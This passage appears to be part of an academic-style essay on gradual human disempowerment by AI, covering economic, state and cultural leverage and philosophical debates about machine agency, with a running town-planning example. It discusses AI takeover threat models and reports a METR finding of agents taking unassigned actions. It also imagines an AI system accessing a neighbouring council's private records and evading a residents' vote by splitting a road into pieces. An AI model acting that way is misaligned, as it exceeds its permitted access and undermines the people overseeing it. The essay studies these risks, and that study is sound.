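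Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduce people's demands for a say, and that oil pays for repression. Because countries differ in many other ways, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time, using records that went back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil that foreign companies had run. If they are right, averaging over a much longer period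 would hide the effect.

Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic. It already had strong democratic institutions when companies found oil there in the late 1960s, and it has since saved much of the revenue in a public fund. This suggests that a country with accountable institutions has a good chance of keeping them when it becomes rich from oil. But the Norwegian state still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them as teachers, nurses and soldiers, so Norway does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

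The same difference limits the comparison with every oil state. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but even the richest oil monarchies have had to hire people to patrol streets and run ministries. AI might replace both the taxpayers and the staff. Evidence from oil states could therefore understate the danger, although it also gives little support to the idea that a state abandons its people whenever it stops needing their taxes.

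### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, values and customs as well as art. They compare its development to biological evolution, because ideas that people repeat survive and others die out. A good bread recipe spreads because the people who use it eat well. Harmful ideas spread too, but if a sect persuades its members to starve, they soon die and can no longer spread its beliefs. Culture has always needed people to keep it going, and this has limited how much it could harm them.

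This limit could weaken if AI systems write, recommend and even read much of what circulates. An ideology that was disastrous for people might then survive without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, defensive persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later AI models. Sydney spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily, and models from other companies can now fall into a similar persona after a few lines of prompting.

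People would have good reasons to let AI play a larger part in culture. An AI companion can be patient and affectionate at any hour, and AI can cheaply make songs and stories for a single person. Human culture might even flourish in some ways while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now make more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

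The first premise is weaker for culture than for the economy or the state, because a cultural institution can need people without serving them. A newspaper needs readers, but it can keep them by frightening them. Readers have leverage only if they are able and willing to stop reading. It is also harder to say what counts as a loss, since culture shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who grew up with AI companions may sincerely prefer them to human friends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content people create, but this measures participation rather than influence. Listeners who choose a machine-made song for their own reasons, and would drop it if they stopped liking it, still have some influence over what gets made.

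### Whether one system can protect people from another

People who lose influence in one area might be able to use their influence in another to get it back. For example, workers who lose their jobs could vote for a tax on AI companies and an income for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues give three replies to this argument.

Their first point is that one system's influence on another can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public opinion. AI companies that profit from replacing people would have a similar reason to lobby against rules that slow them down.

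The second reply is that a remedy may only move the problem. If unemployed residents live on a state income, they depend less on employers and more on the government, which gains leverage over them. If the government polices AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they can see and say. Giving voters more direct control over the government could help with both problems, but it would also make the government more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters.

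This is a good reason to design remedies carefully, but it does not show that they fail. A yearly grant that ministers can cut would leave residents in much the same position as the subjects of Pettit's generous ruler. Shares that residents own outright and courts protect would be harder to take away. Independent courts and a free press could also monitor the government that pays the grant. These protections depend on people too, as Kulveit and colleagues would say, but their argument succeeds only if all the protections weaken at about the same time.

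Kulveit and colleagues' third reply is that the same incentives to use AI exist everywhere, because companies want profits, governments want to keep up with rival countries, and individuals want help and companionship. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind one that doesn't, so they think such limits would mostly delay the loss of influence unless many countries adopted them together.

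### Resistance and new leverage

People may resist these changes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh for similar scenarios in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks both accounts include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. For example, if AI takes people's jobs, the unemployed may organise, win elections and restrict AI, which would slow further losses. He thinks the accounts rely too much on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

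Jedlička also thinks people will respond both to what AI does and to what they expect from it. When customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. Fear of losing all influence could similarly set off a political conflict long before machines had replaced most workers. He calls this a "social singularity". It would make a smooth decline in human influence less likely, but the outcome could still be bad, because the conflict itself could cause some of the worst disruption.

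Jedlička's criticism of what *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasises is fair, but he overstates what it leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They argue that the pressures in each system weaken resistance in the others, and they discuss how AI could help governments prevent protests. They also say that people can still intervene. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes and boycotts work while others need the participants, so opposition has a much better chance if it begins early than if it waits until the harm is obvious. If Jedlička is right that expectations alone can mobilise people, they may well act in time.

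Another objection is that AI could give people new influence as well as take away the old kind. A resident who could never read 2,000 plans might have an AI representative that read them all, warned her about the road past her house and found neighbours who shared her concern. Thousands of people could agree on a boycott in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates like this as one remedy, because they could advocate for people's interests and keep up with a fast-moving economy.

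AI representatives would help people make better use of the leverage they have. The bus drivers would bargain better with a brilliant negotiator, but if the company no longer needed them, the negotiator would have nothing to threaten it with. People who can still withhold their votes, their savings or the money they spend as customers could gain a lot, provided they could be sure that the representative worked for them and not for the company that supplied it. AI representatives would therefore do more to help people coordinate than to make up for lost leverage, and they would be most useful while people still have some leverage.

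### Reversible and permanent loss

If a council lets its AI system plan every road this year, residents lose influence over those roads. They can regain influence over future roads by electing councillors who cancel the contract and hire planners. Kulveit and colleagues make the much stronger claim that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define humanity as permanently disempowered only if it loses both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of restoring that influence. This could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous. Delegating a great deal to AI systems is not enough, because people may still have the right to decide, alternatives to those systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They require separate evidence for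 each step, so showing that people have handed over authority does not establish that they cannot take it back.

In the town, residents might lose these means one at a time. The last trained planner retires, and no nearby college still teaches planning. The roads, drains and buses come to depend on software that nobody can switch off for a week without flooding the town. The company's taxes pay for the schools, so cancelling the contract would close some of them. After each step the residents could still regain control, but it would take longer and cost more. At some point they might still have the legal right to take back control but no realistic way to do it.

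People have recovered from deep disempowerment before. India won independence from Britain partly because Indians boycotted British goods and refused to cooperate with the colonial administration. Those methods depended on Britain's need for Indian customers, clerks and soldiers. Such recoveries are therefore consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The process they describe would be unusual because it would remove the means people have used to reverse other losses of power.

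This makes a permanent loss of influence possible, but it does not show that it is likely. All the main ways to regain influence would have to close, in every country that could help the others, before enough people reacted. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not estimate its probability. A reversible loss requires much less to go wrong, and it would still matter to people who spent twenty years without a say in how their town developed.

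### What experts expect

Technology experts were split when the Pew Research Center asked them in 2022 how much control people would keep over important decisions. According to Pew's report, *The Future of Human Agency*, they agreed that powerful companies and governments would expand AI's role in daily life in useful ways, but many worried that people would have less control over their choices. Surveys like this record expert opinion, so they cannot settle the question.

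A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 specific risks over the next five years. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own fields. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

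One of the 24 risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which 127 of the experts counted among their fields. It ranked outside the top five both for average severity and for how often experts chose it as a top concern. But the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance each of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

The experts were more worried about some of the changes that could cost people their leverage. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power at 18% if current practices continued, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 25%. With precautions, their estimate fell to 11%, the same figure they gave for inequality and unemployment. Over 23% of the experts chose the centralisation of power as one of their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri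 and colleagues discuss why this risk persists, citing the argument that power is spread widely today because economies, states and cultures need human work and consent.

In their comments, the experts understood loss of agency in different ways. One pointed to people who rely on AI for emotional support, and feared more suicides among young people. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions, because cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. A third expected people to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI systems that they could not simply switch them off, and thought the chance to prevent the worst outcomes might lie within the next five years.

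These percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Nearly 80% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The ranking of loss of agency, however, could be too low. The experts saw a definition that combined handing key decisions to AI with feeling disempowered and becoming "cognitively enfeebled", and the scale had no separate category for lost influence. An expert who expected people to lose influence slowly over thirty years, without any deaths, could without contradiction have rated the harm by 2030 as minor.

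## Whether agency passes from people to machines

The bus drivers lost their leverage once the buses could drive themselves, but the buses didn't gain it, because a driverless bus never asks for a raise. People can evidently lose influence without any machine gaining it, and Kulveit and colleagues need no more than that for their argument about gradual disempowerment. Supporters of the transfer view need two further claims:

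1. Machines can have agency.
2. The agency that machines gain is the agency that people lose.

Wong (2025) objects that writers on artificial agents give ethical and practical reasons for treating them as agents, but assume that artificial agency is possible. But philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for agency, and one example helps to compare them. Suppose the council asks its AI system to find room for 300 homes. Like other current AI agents, the system can run other programs, so it searches the land records, writes code to compare sites, finds that its best site floods, and switches to another. It works for hours without help and then sends the councillors a plan.

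### Beliefs, goals and groups

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed one of the easiest tests of agency to pass. We take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* quotes Dennett's rule that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. The solar system fails because astronomers predict the planets' motion from physical laws and would gain nothing by attributing goals to them. The housing system passes because anyone who treats it as looking for dry land near the station can predict that it will drop a site that floods, without knowing its code.

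One worry is that the result seems to depend on the observer, because an engineer who could trace every calculation inside the system would not need to mention its goals. Dennett's reply to such objections was that she would miss a real pattern. The system would have dropped the flooded site even if its calculations had run quite differently, and she could explain this only by saying what it was looking for.

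In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit set conditions for agency that concern the system itself. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. List's example is going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the book treats these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. If the conditions are sufficient, anything that meets them is an agent, whether or not it is alive.

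List and Pettit wanted their conditions for agency to cover firms, courts and states. List argues that social scientists cannot explain what such bodies do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us a provisional reason to believe they are agents. The same reasoning excludes the pedestrians on a street, since nobody explains their behavior by attributing a joint goal to them. List thinks AI systems can qualify as agents in much the same way as firms.

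The housing system has a record of which sites flood, an instruction to find room for 300 homes, and the means to act on both. A council's minutes and budget are also only text, but they express the council's beliefs and goals because the council acts on them. Anyone who accepts that a council is an agent therefore can't deny that the system is one just because it has no brain. A possible reason to treat them differently is that a council consists of people who already have aims, and the system does not.

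### Agency in degrees

Perhaps we should ask how much agency a machine has, and what kind. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, or to a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand could follow the same path as the larva, but only because the current carried it.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents on four scales from 0 to 5, without requiring them to have human-like mental states. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so the same ability counts for more on a real road than in a simulation. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals an agent has to balance, and generality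 rises with the range of tasks it can do. The table gives their scores for a program that plays the board game Go, two older chatbots (one of which could use tools such as a web browser) and a driverless car.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

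The housing system would score at least as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does most of the work alone but leaves the critical decision to the councillors, which is level 3 for autonomy. It can change the town only through people who read its plan and build from it, which limits its efficacy to about 3.

Now suppose the councillors start approving its plans without reading them. The software is the same, but in practice it now makes the critical decisions too, and the builders work from drawings that nobody has checked. Its scores for autonomy and efficacy arguably both go up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that an agent's profile can change with how people deploy it. People can therefore give a machine more agency, as these scales measure it, by paying less attention.

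A machine might score highly on all four scales without understanding anything. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that AI has made it possible to act successfully without being intelligent. He contrasts AI with a sea wave, which has effects but cannot learn to improve them. In a 2004 paper with J. W. Sanders, he counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it responds. The housing system meets all three conditions if choosing a new search method after a flood report counts as changing its rules.

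Floridi supported his view partly by citing chatbot mistakes, such as ChatGPT's failure in January 2023 to work out that the only daughter of Laura's mother is Laura. He accepted that such errors soon disappear, so they are weak evidence about newer systems. His main point is that language models work on the form of texts, not their meaning. Better answers do not refute this, but they make it harder to say what understanding would add.

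Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a lecture by Floridi, also describes AI systems as acting without intention. Floridi's claim that machines have agency therefore gives little support to the transfer view. If he is right, machines have a new kind of agency, different from the kind people exercise when they act for reasons. People never had this new kind, so they could not have lost it to machines.

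### Aims of one's own

The housing system chose its sites but not its task. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) calls this autonomy in means, as opposed to autonomy in ends. The paper says a system has "functional agency" if it can act towards an objective, represent the outcomes of its actions, and adapt when those outcomes change. A thermostat lacks functional agency because it cannot adapt. If someone puts a lamp beneath it, it will keep switching off the heating in a cold room. The housing system has functional agency because it would recalculate the walk to the station if a footbridge closed.

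*We the Doomers*, a Western University essay by an engineering academic, points out that AI agents have always got their goals from outside, for example from a product manager who turns a company's requirements into a task. But many human agents also get their goals from someone else. An heir's steward who rents farms to local families because she told him to is still an agent. He also has aims of his own, such as feeding his children, and he would resign if her orders became monstrous.

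Some philosophers think a machine would need something similar. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers an argument based on John Haugeland's idea that an agent with goals must "give a damn", which requires a body and a place in a social world. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues argued in 2009 that agents set their own norms, as a bacterium does when it swims towards the sugar it needs to stay alive. The housing system probably fails both standards, since it is no better or worse off if the town never builds a home. Bales doubts that Haugeland's idea settles the matter, because future systems might give a damn, and a system that pursued a goal without caring about it could still gain power.

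Others require consciousness. Kenneth Himma, for example, argued in 2009 that only conscious beings can be moral agents, meaning agents who can be held accountable for what they do. Researchers have not agreed on how to test whether an AI system is conscious, so we cannot tell whether the housing system meets this requirement. If all agency required consciousness, councils and companies would probably not be agents, because few people think a council has experiences beyond those of its members. List avoids the problem by separating intentional agency from moral agency. He thinks consciousness could give a machine a stronger moral status, but he does not require it for acting on beliefs and goals.

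The question about aims became more pressing in August 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken actions in July that nobody had assigned to them. Such actions may still serve an assigned aim. Suppose the housing system, without asking, gets into a neighbouring council's private records. It might be using forbidden means to pursue the aim the council gave it, because the records help it to find land. Or its training might have left it with an aim that nobody intended, such as getting a high score from whoever checks its work.

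Researchers could tell these apart by changing the assignment and seeing which behaviour persists. If the council asked the system to count trees instead and it still went through the neighbours' records, the assignment could not explain why. If it neglected the trees to do so, that would be stronger evidence that it had aims of its own. Without such tests, unassigned actions show that a system has a good deal of autonomy in means, but are weak evidence of whether it has its own aims.

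Even an aim that persisted might only be left over from training. It could still be the machine's own, since people owe many of their aims to their genes and their parents. But people can also weigh an aim against others and give it up, and Chai and Railton note that natural agents form and modify their end goals as well as their plans. A machine that did this reliably could reasonably be said to act for reasons of its own. For now, it is fairly clear that machines have agency in the sense of pursuing goals flexibly, but much less clear that they have the fuller agency that people have.

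### Four combinations of loss and gain

The second claim needs its own evidence, because whether people lose agency doesn't determine whether machines gain it. The table gives an example from the town of each of the four combinations, where agency means the flexible pursuit of goals.

| Do people lose agency? | Does a machine gain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The AI system approves roads by itself, and councillors can no longer stop one |
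| Yes | No | A fixed formula approves every road with a high enough traffic score, and councillors can no longer change it |
| No | Yes | The system designs a park for an old quarry that nobody had time to plan, and councillors can still reject the design |
| No | No | A planner measures a field with ordinary mapping software |

Councillors are equally powerless under the formula and under the AI system. But the formula does not look for roads to build or find another route when the first one floods, so it is hard to see it as having gained any agency. A capable AI system can also reduce people's agency without gaining any itself. Miehling and colleagues cite work by Mitelut and colleagues on "agency loss", in which AI correctly follows what people want but makes them more predictable and dependent. A resident who lets an assistant plan all her evenings may become unable to plan one herself,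 even though the assistant only does what she asks.

At the quarry, by contrast, the system plans a park that nobody was otherwise going to plan, so it takes no decision away from anyone. Much of the machine work in the town could be like this, because the office could never have drawn up most of its new plans without the system.

People can lose agency while a machine gains it, without any agency passing from one to the other. For example, a national ministry might take over a town's roads in the same month that the town council lets an AI system set the bus timetable. The councillors would lose power over roads and the machine would gain some over buses, but the power the councillors lost would have gone to the ministry. To establish a transfer, one has to show that the machine now makes the same decisions people used to make, and that people cannot make them because the machine does.

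### Rights, skills and responsibility

Only some parts of agency can pass to a machine in this way. The right to make a final decision is one of them, because only one party can hold it. If the AI system makes the final decision on a road, the councillors don't. But as long as the council could realistically take the decision back, it has only delegated it.

Skills are different because machines copy them. Training a system on the planners' drawings doesn't make the planners worse at drawing. If they draw worse five years later, they have lost the skill through lack of practice, and they could have kept it without taking anything away from the machine. Leverage can pass to other people, as the bus drivers' leverage did to the company that owns the buses.

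When a machine learns from experience, there may be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. In a 2004 paper that introduced the term "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control it, but that neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully do so. It would be unfair to blame them for behaviour they could neither foresee nor prevent, and there seems little point in blaming the machine.

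One reply is that people can be held responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine, much as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite. List similarly proposes that, for high-stakes uses, regulators permit an autonomous system only if it can function as a moral agent, someone has taken on liability for it, or both. Such a rule would ensure that somebody pays for the damage, but that person may have done nothing wrong, so part of the gap Matthias described would remain.

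Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the nearest human operator takes the blame. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In the town, the person most likely to be blamed in this way is the planner who initialled the design of a dangerous junction after four hours with the drawings.

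Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whom people blame when an AI system hacks bank accounts. About 160 people in Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story. In one version, a user tells the system to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money. In the third, the system decides by itself to seek money to gain influence. Participants rated the blame for the user and for the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

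| What the user chose | What the AI chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the method | Neither | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The goal | The method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither | The goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but they didn't blame it any more when it also chose the goal. Most philosophers who require an agent to choose its own ends would expect the choice of goal to matter a great deal. Participants may have objected to the hacking itself, whatever the money was for. The user's score was also surprisingly high in the last version, where the user hadn't asked for anything like this.

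Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants consistently saw the person as more of a cause, even when a person and an AI had done the same thing. This matches Elish's worry about the planner, who, like the person here, carries out what a machine has proposed. In another version, adding the system's developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

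These ratings show how people react to short fictional stories, and people can be wrong about who is responsible. Blaming a machine also creates a practical problem, because a machine cannot pay for the damage or resign. If the residents of a flooded street mostly blame the software, the councillors who chose it may face few consequences.

### Marx, Ellul, Winner and Latour

Long before AI, writers worried about agency passing to machines. Karl Marx described something like this transfer in his notebooks of 1857–58, in a passage now called the "Fragment on Machines". He wrote that a craftsman uses a hand tool with his own skill, but in a factory the machine has the skill and strength, and the worker watches over it and keeps it running. To the worker, Marx argued, the scientific knowledge built into the machine is an alien power.

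Marx thought that the owners ruled the factory, not the machines. The machines belonged to capital, and the workers had to fit in with them because the owners gained from it. So machines gain capability, but the agency that workers lose goes to other people. Marx did not regard this loss as permanent, because he also thought that machines could shorten the work that society needs and leave people more time to develop themselves.

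Jacques Ellul doubted that even the owners were in charge. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" to mean all the methods people have rationally developed for maximum efficiency, in offices and schools as well as factories. He argued that once people have compared two methods, they have no real choice, because they will take the more efficient one, and an official who signs the form only records the result. Ellul called technique autonomous, but a set of methods has no beliefs and does not act, so he was describing people losing agency without machines gaining any, as with the traffic formula. He probably exaggerated, since people sometimes choose a less efficient option. Many towns, for example, have closed their market streets to cars, even though this slows driving across the centre.

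In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Langdon Winner explained how technology could seem out of control without having a will of its own. People build large systems, fail to foresee the consequences and drift along with them. They may also change their ends to suit the means they have, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". For example, the council might start judging its planning office by how many plans it completes, because the AI system is good at completing plans. The councillors would have adopted that aim themselves, but without much thought. Winner's account is more hopeful than Ellul's, because people who have drifted can take back control.

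Bruno Latour would have rejected the table of four combinations, because it treats people and machines as separate holders of agency. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he describes how a speed bump makes drivers slow down even if they care only about their suspension. Engineers have in effect moved part of a police officer's job into the road. He also argued that a person with a gun is a different agent from either the person or the gun alone. On this view, agency belongs to the person and the object together, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has moved from one to the other.

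Latour is right that a planner with an AI system can do things that neither could do alone. But he counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, which would include a stream that floods a meadow. That definition is too broad for deciding whether people have lost agency, because it leaves out reasons. A speed bump will go on delaying ambulances after the school beside it has closed and its engineer has retired, even though nobody has a reason to slow traffic there any more.

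### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales offers a more exact way to distinguish a transfer from a plain loss. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then have to lose any. They would if one party's power were always another's weakness, but Bales replies that this idea confuses two kinds of power. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, so if one party has it, someone else is subject to it. Power to do things can grow for one party without shrinking for another. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and her patients gain years of life.

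The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. This is a reason to seek the power to do things, so it does not follow directly that people would lose anything. Bales therefore examines three ways they might.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A good basketball coach tells players what to do, but this isn't domination, because the players consent and the coach is trying to help them improve. Of the three, domination is the closest to a transfer of agency, because if AI systems could decide where the townspeople worked, they would hold a power that the townspeople used to hold over their own lives.

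Bales thinks AI systems would have a reason to take such power only within a certain range of ability. If they were too weak, they could not control people, and if they were strong enough, they would not need human labour and human resistance would not threaten them. Perhaps no system would fall within that range. Even if one did, it might do better to pay people than to force them to work, since people who are forced may fight back, possibly with help from other AI systems.

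Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships. AI systems could cause it without controlling anyone. If they took nearly all the water and farmland around a town, the residents could no longer live there. The machines would gain the water and land but not the residents' ability to raise a family, so that part of human agency would disappear rather than pass to the machines.

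Disenfranchisement happens when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales mainly has in mind cases in which AI systems make those decisions instead, which would be transfers of agency. But people would be just as powerless if nobody made the decisions, as in Ellul's account. Bales also imagines a case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People would then have no say in most of what civilisation did, although they would have lost nothing they had ever controlled. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

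The most radical outcomes become plausible mainly if AI systems have goals with a very wide scope. A system that must advise on one share trade within the next minute needs few resources and has no reason to try to control civilisation. A system that tries to make as much money as possible, without any limit, could always use more resources. Bales considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative and is sceptical about an AI takeover, but he accepts that many systems with modest goals might together do similar harm.

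The right response to a loss of agency also depends on whether that agency has passed to a machine. Suppose a town's residents vote against a road and it goes ahead anyway. If an AI system got round the vote by proposing the same road in three shorter pieces, it is pursuing an aim that conflicts with theirs, and the council needs to restrain it or change its goal. But if the road goes ahead because nobody knows how to take it off the builders' schedule, restraining the machine would not help, and somebody in the planning office would have to learn how the schedule works.

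## Whether people can keep the direction while machines do the work

A machine can have some agency and still serve aims that people choose. The heir directs her steward even though he has far more agency than any current machine. Supporters of the division view think people can direct machines in the same way on a large scale, even if machines do nearly everything.

### An early proposal

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, decide on criteria and evaluate results, while computers would do the routine work in between, such as searching, calculating and plotting. People would also deal with rare situations that nobody had written a program for. He took his model from the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it and is that insect's only source of food.

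His evidence came from trying to track how he spent his own working time in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, then saw what they meant as soon as he had finished. Once he had to compare six experiments that each used a different definition of the same ratio. Making the figures comparable took several hours of calculation, after which he learned what he needed in a few seconds. If a machine had done the plotting and calculating, he would have given up very little of the direction of his work. But he
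 had recorded only his own work, and he hoped that he wasn't typical.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. The partnership might last 10 years or 500 before that happens. If people should set the goals only because they are better at it, this division of work ends when machines catch up. Anyone who wants it to last needs another reason. One such reason, which underlies Yao's case of perfect execution, is that a machine's skill gives it no authority over people's aims.

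He also warned about a different arrangement, in which designers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people with whatever they could not automate. The people in such a system mainly help the machine, and they may work hard all day without directing anything.

### Whether a machine only does what people put into it

In the same year, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people were too confident about staying in charge. He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, from which many inferred that people could always interfere with a machine and change its policy. His counterexample was a program that played draughts. The programmer chose which features of a position it should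 consider, but the program adjusted how much each one counted by going over past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener worried most about speed. He accepted that people can probably understand anything a machine does eventually, but they may understand it only after the machine has finished, just as a driver with good brakes can still react too late to avoid a wall. He also compared people who run fast machines to patients with ataxia, who fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs, even though their muscles are sound. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to a council if nobody knows when to press it.

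Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's draughts program, replied a few months later. He insisted that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", according to the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have come from the programmer, either directly or through rules the programmer set. The press repeated this reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts deny that electronic brains threaten to take over the world. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good.

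Samuel was mostly talking about where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener about whether people can correct the machine in time. Suppose a council tells its AI system to choose the cheapest route for a new road, and the land records list the old cemetery at almost nothing. The road goes through the cemetery. The instruction and the prices both came from the council, so Samuel could say that the machine added nothing of its own. But nobody chose to dig up the graves, and if the councillors find out only after the diggers have left, they didn't direct the choice of route.

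Samuel's claim also fits present AI systems less well than it fitted his own program. Engineers still decide how to train these systems, but they don't write the rules that determine the responses, and often can't say what those rules are. His later verdict doesn't answer Wiener's argument, because computers could do a great deal of good before 1981 without being hard to stop.

### The division view in four premises

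Supporters of the division view therefore need more than the claim that a machine's aims come from people. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can settle their aims separately from the means of achieving them.
2. Directing work takes much less time and effort than doing it.
3. The people who direct can tell whether a result meets their aim.
4. The machines' work does not reshape people's aims.

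If all four premises are true, machines can take over almost all of the work while people keep the direction. The premises overlap with the conditions for delegation, but an arrangement that meets those conditions today can stop meeting them as the machines speed up. Defenders of the division view have to explain why people would still keep the direction when that happens.

### Aims that people revise as they work

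The American philosopher John Dewey rejected the first premise decades before anyone applied it to computers. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that aims arise within activity. People were already shooting before they set up targets, and they did so to make shooting more effective and more interesting. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he used Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners find the meat tastes wonderful, and people then burn down houses whenever they want some. The story is absurd because nobody can sensibly decide whether to have roast pork without asking what it takes to get it. Dewey called the aims that guide action "ends-in-view" and thought people should revise them as they learn about the means.

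Councils often give sincere instructions that don't yet fully describe what they want. Suppose the councillors ask for 300 homes near the station, and the first plan puts 80 of them on the allotments, which nobody had thought about. When the councillors see the plan, they realise they want to keep the allotments, and they settle for 220 homes.

Licklider's view was closer to Dewey's than to the first premise. He thought that people could formulate some problems only with a computer's help, and he quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the question is "What is the question?" So the premise is false as it stands, and Licklider, one of the first people to propose the division, did not rely on it. The division may need only a weaker premise, that people can revise their aims just by looking at what a machine produces. The councillors learned about the allotments from a plan that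 none of them had drawn. With an AI system they could look at ten plans in an afternoon, each giving up something different, and might understand their own priorities better than after waiting months for one plan.

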